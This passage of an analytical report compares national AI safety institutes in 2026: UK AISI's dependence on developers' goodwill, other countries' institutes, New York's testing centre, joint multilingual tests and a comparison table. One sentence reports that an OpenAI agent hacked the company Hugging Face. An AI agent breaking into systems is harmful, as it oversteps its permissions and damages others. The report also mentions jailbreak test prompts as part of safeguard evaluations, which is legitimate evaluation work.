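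The point about late evidence is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the warning hard to refute, because the directors expect a lack of clear evidence beforehand. They could make the warning easier to check by publishing what they expect to observe by certain dates and how confident they are.

The announcements required very little of developers. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only change to the law announced that day, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The institute had persuaded the prime minister, who still had no legal power to make a company show the institute a model.

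The diplomacy is also slow. Britain will chair the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. If the recent rate continues, models will by then be able to complete hacking tasks about five times as long as those they can complete now.

### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

The most serious criticism of UK AISI is that companies can stop cooperating when they choose. When the press reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The reply was true but didn't answer the criticism, because a test of one company's model reveals nothing about another's. The company with the most worrying model may also have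 the most reason to withhold it.

An institute that relies on developers for continued access may also withhold criticism of them. The evidence for this is mixed. UK AISI leaves companies' names out of its Trends Report, which spares them embarrassment, but it published its unflattering simulations of GPT-6 Astra shortly after OpenAI had given it early access.

Members of Parliament have begun to doubt whether the arrangement can last. After an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter also expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job. The friendly relationships that give the institute access to companies can also lead people to leave government for jobs at those companies.

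*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies might be less welcoming to a tester that publicly backed regulation, but a tester that opposed it would be defending those companies' interests.

UK AISI has also been quicker to respond to ministers than to Parliament. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had not confirmed the committee's request for a meeting in July until that week. The date it then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. The summer holidays explain some of the delay, but the committee was investigating AI at the time and should not have needed a public letter to arrange a conversation with the government's own experts.

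### The institutes of other countries

The OECD says the UK institute was the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Several of them adopted its name but mostly work differently, coordinating research, writing guidance or funding universities. Few have a large team that attacks unreleased models.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security and technical skills. It started with a few dozen people and focused on advising industry. In September 2024 it published a guide to red-teaming, which explains how companies can plan an attack on their own AI system and act on the results. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 but had no access to Mythos Preview six months later, so such an agreement evidently doesn't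 entitle an institute to any particular model.

South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. It has a firmer legal basis than the UK institute because South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly provides for a safety institute under the science minister. The ministry is responsible for enforcing the Act's duties on developers, so the institute is still a research body. It has taken part in the international joint tests described below.

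In 2024, Singapore made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI testing institute. The government had already put S$50 million into the centre. Singapore has no frontier developer of its own. It has specialised in testing how models behave in different languages, which the British and American institutes do less of, and it led much of the joint testing with other institutes.

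Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, used the acronym CAISI before the American institute did. It is part of the federal innovation department and started with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, which is not far below what Congress gives the American institute. Much of the money goes to outside researchers. The Canadian institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for alignment research that had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects by February 2026.

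Australia was late to set up an institute. Leung visited in 2025 to talk to government leaders, and the Australian AI Safety Institute opened in the industry department in 2026 with A$29.9 million. Its clearest product so far is a May 2026 agreement with UK AISI to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods.

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), announced in January 2025, coordinates four existing bodies and has no separate organisation of its own. The four include the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA operates under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry, and has joined the international tests. India's institute, also announced that January, is a network of universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI Mission. It has mostly supported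 projects such as detecting deepfakes.

China's equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It links existing universities, state research bodies and laboratories. It seems designed mainly to represent China in discussions abroad, while its members do the technical work. In July 2025 one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI and then tested models against it. None of the models crossed the framework's "red lines", but the testers couldn't rule out that most had reached the lower warning level for biology and chemistry.

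The association has no power over developers, but the Chinese government does control releases. Before launching a public chatbot, a company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration and complete a security assessment. Much of that assessment concerns forbidden political and social content, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. This is close to a licensing system, which Britain and the United States lack, but it is aimed at different dangers.

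### New York's testing centre

In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a state institute, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test frontier systems independently, do scientific research and train safety specialists (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems, and whether the systems give dangerous answers or compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

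The centre will be at Binghamton University and will use computers from the state's Empire AI programme (News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). It is due to bring together more than 80 scientists, which could be more people than CAISI has, though academics who contribute part of their time aren't equivalent to full-time testers. New state rules on safety and transparency take effect in January (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026), and the centre's experts could help officials judge what companies disclose under those rules.

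The White House does not directly control the centre, so the centre could publish a critical report on an American model even if CAISI published nothing. Its weakness will be access to models, since a company that can withhold one from the British government can also withhold it from a university in upstate New York.

### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes" and describes a narrower aim, to agree on how to measure AI. The members were still working on that when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

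Their third joint test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the half on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and UK AISI led the half on hacking. Testers from several countries ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. The participants cared more about the method than the scores, because teams can only compare results if they agree on details such as how many attempts an agent gets and what counts as success.

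An earlier exercise, in February 2025, shows more clearly why countries should test together. The participants translated more than 6,000 requests and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The requests covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking attempts. Both an AI model and human speakers of each language judged the answers.

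The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, but so did the reliability of the AI judge, which makes differences in the safeguards harder to measure. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. If the AI judge makes no errors in English but mistakes one Telugu refusal in ten for a harmful answer, the measured refusal rate in Telugu will be 81 per cent, and the nine-point gap will come entirely from the judge. Only people who speak Telugu could discover this, and UK AISI can't hire speakers of every language.

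The network has not solved the problem of access. Both models in the language test were open-weight, so nobody needed a developer's permission. UK AISI lets invited foreign partners run standard evaluations on its platform, and Burnham's offer in November could extend this kind of help. But sharing test software with Japan is much easier than sharing an unreleased American model, which belongs to a company and which the White House may not want to leave the country.

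The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, tries to involve companies directly. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reports, and agree to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

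The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open who decides when testing is appropriate. If the developer does, Anthropic could have signed the Call in the summer and still declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1. The Call would be more useful if it named the tester, set a minimum testing period before release and required companies to explain publicly why they skipped a test. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign even this weaker version. The G20 will face the same question when it drafts Burnham's third guardrail, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

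### The institutes side by side

The table below uses figures from when most of the smaller bodies launched. Access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest we have to a direct comparison of which governments a developer trusts or needs.

| Body | Funding | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Power over developers | Example of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement, including Mythos Preview | None | Frontier AI Trends Report |
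| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | Probably a few dozen | By agreement | None | Assessments of Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | From the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | No Mythos Preview; can demand access to models on the EU market | The Commission can fine a developer or withdraw a model | Code of practice for general-purpose models |
| Japan | From its parent agency | A few dozen | No Mythos Preview | None | Red-teaming guide |
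| South Korea | From its parent laboratory | About 30 planned | No Mythos Preview | None of its own | Part in the joint tests |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre | University researchers | No Mythos Preview | None | Leadership of joint tests |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Small office, outside researchers | No Mythos Preview | None | Research grants |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | New in 2026 | No Mythos Preview | None | Agreement with UK AISI |
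| France | From its four members | Its members' staff | No Mythos Preview | None | Part in the joint tests |
| India | From the IndiaAI Mission | Network of partners | No Mythos Preview | None | Deepfake detection projects |
| China | From its members | Its members' staff | No Mythos Preview | None; another agency controls launches | Shanghai laboratory's risk framework |

The best-funded institute in the table also has the most access, but money may not be the reason, because Britain differs from Japan and Canada in many other ways. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British and American intelligence agencies have shared secrets for 80 years, which makes it easier for an American company to hand over a dangerous model. UK AISI also started first, when companies were eager to show that they welcomed scrutiny. A Canadian institute with £66 million a year might get no more access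 than the present one has.

In the EU row, the AI Office has the strongest powers but did not get Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence about how well legal powers work, because Anthropic had not put that model on the general market. The funding column mixes annual budgets with totals for several years, and a university researcher who spends a day a week on testing is not comparable with a full-time member of UK AISI's red team.

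Changes within one institute over time are more informative than comparisons between countries, because most of the things that differ between institutes stay fixed. During the 17 days in September 2026 when developers reportedly withheld new models at the White House's request, UK AISI had the same staff, money and reputation as the week before.
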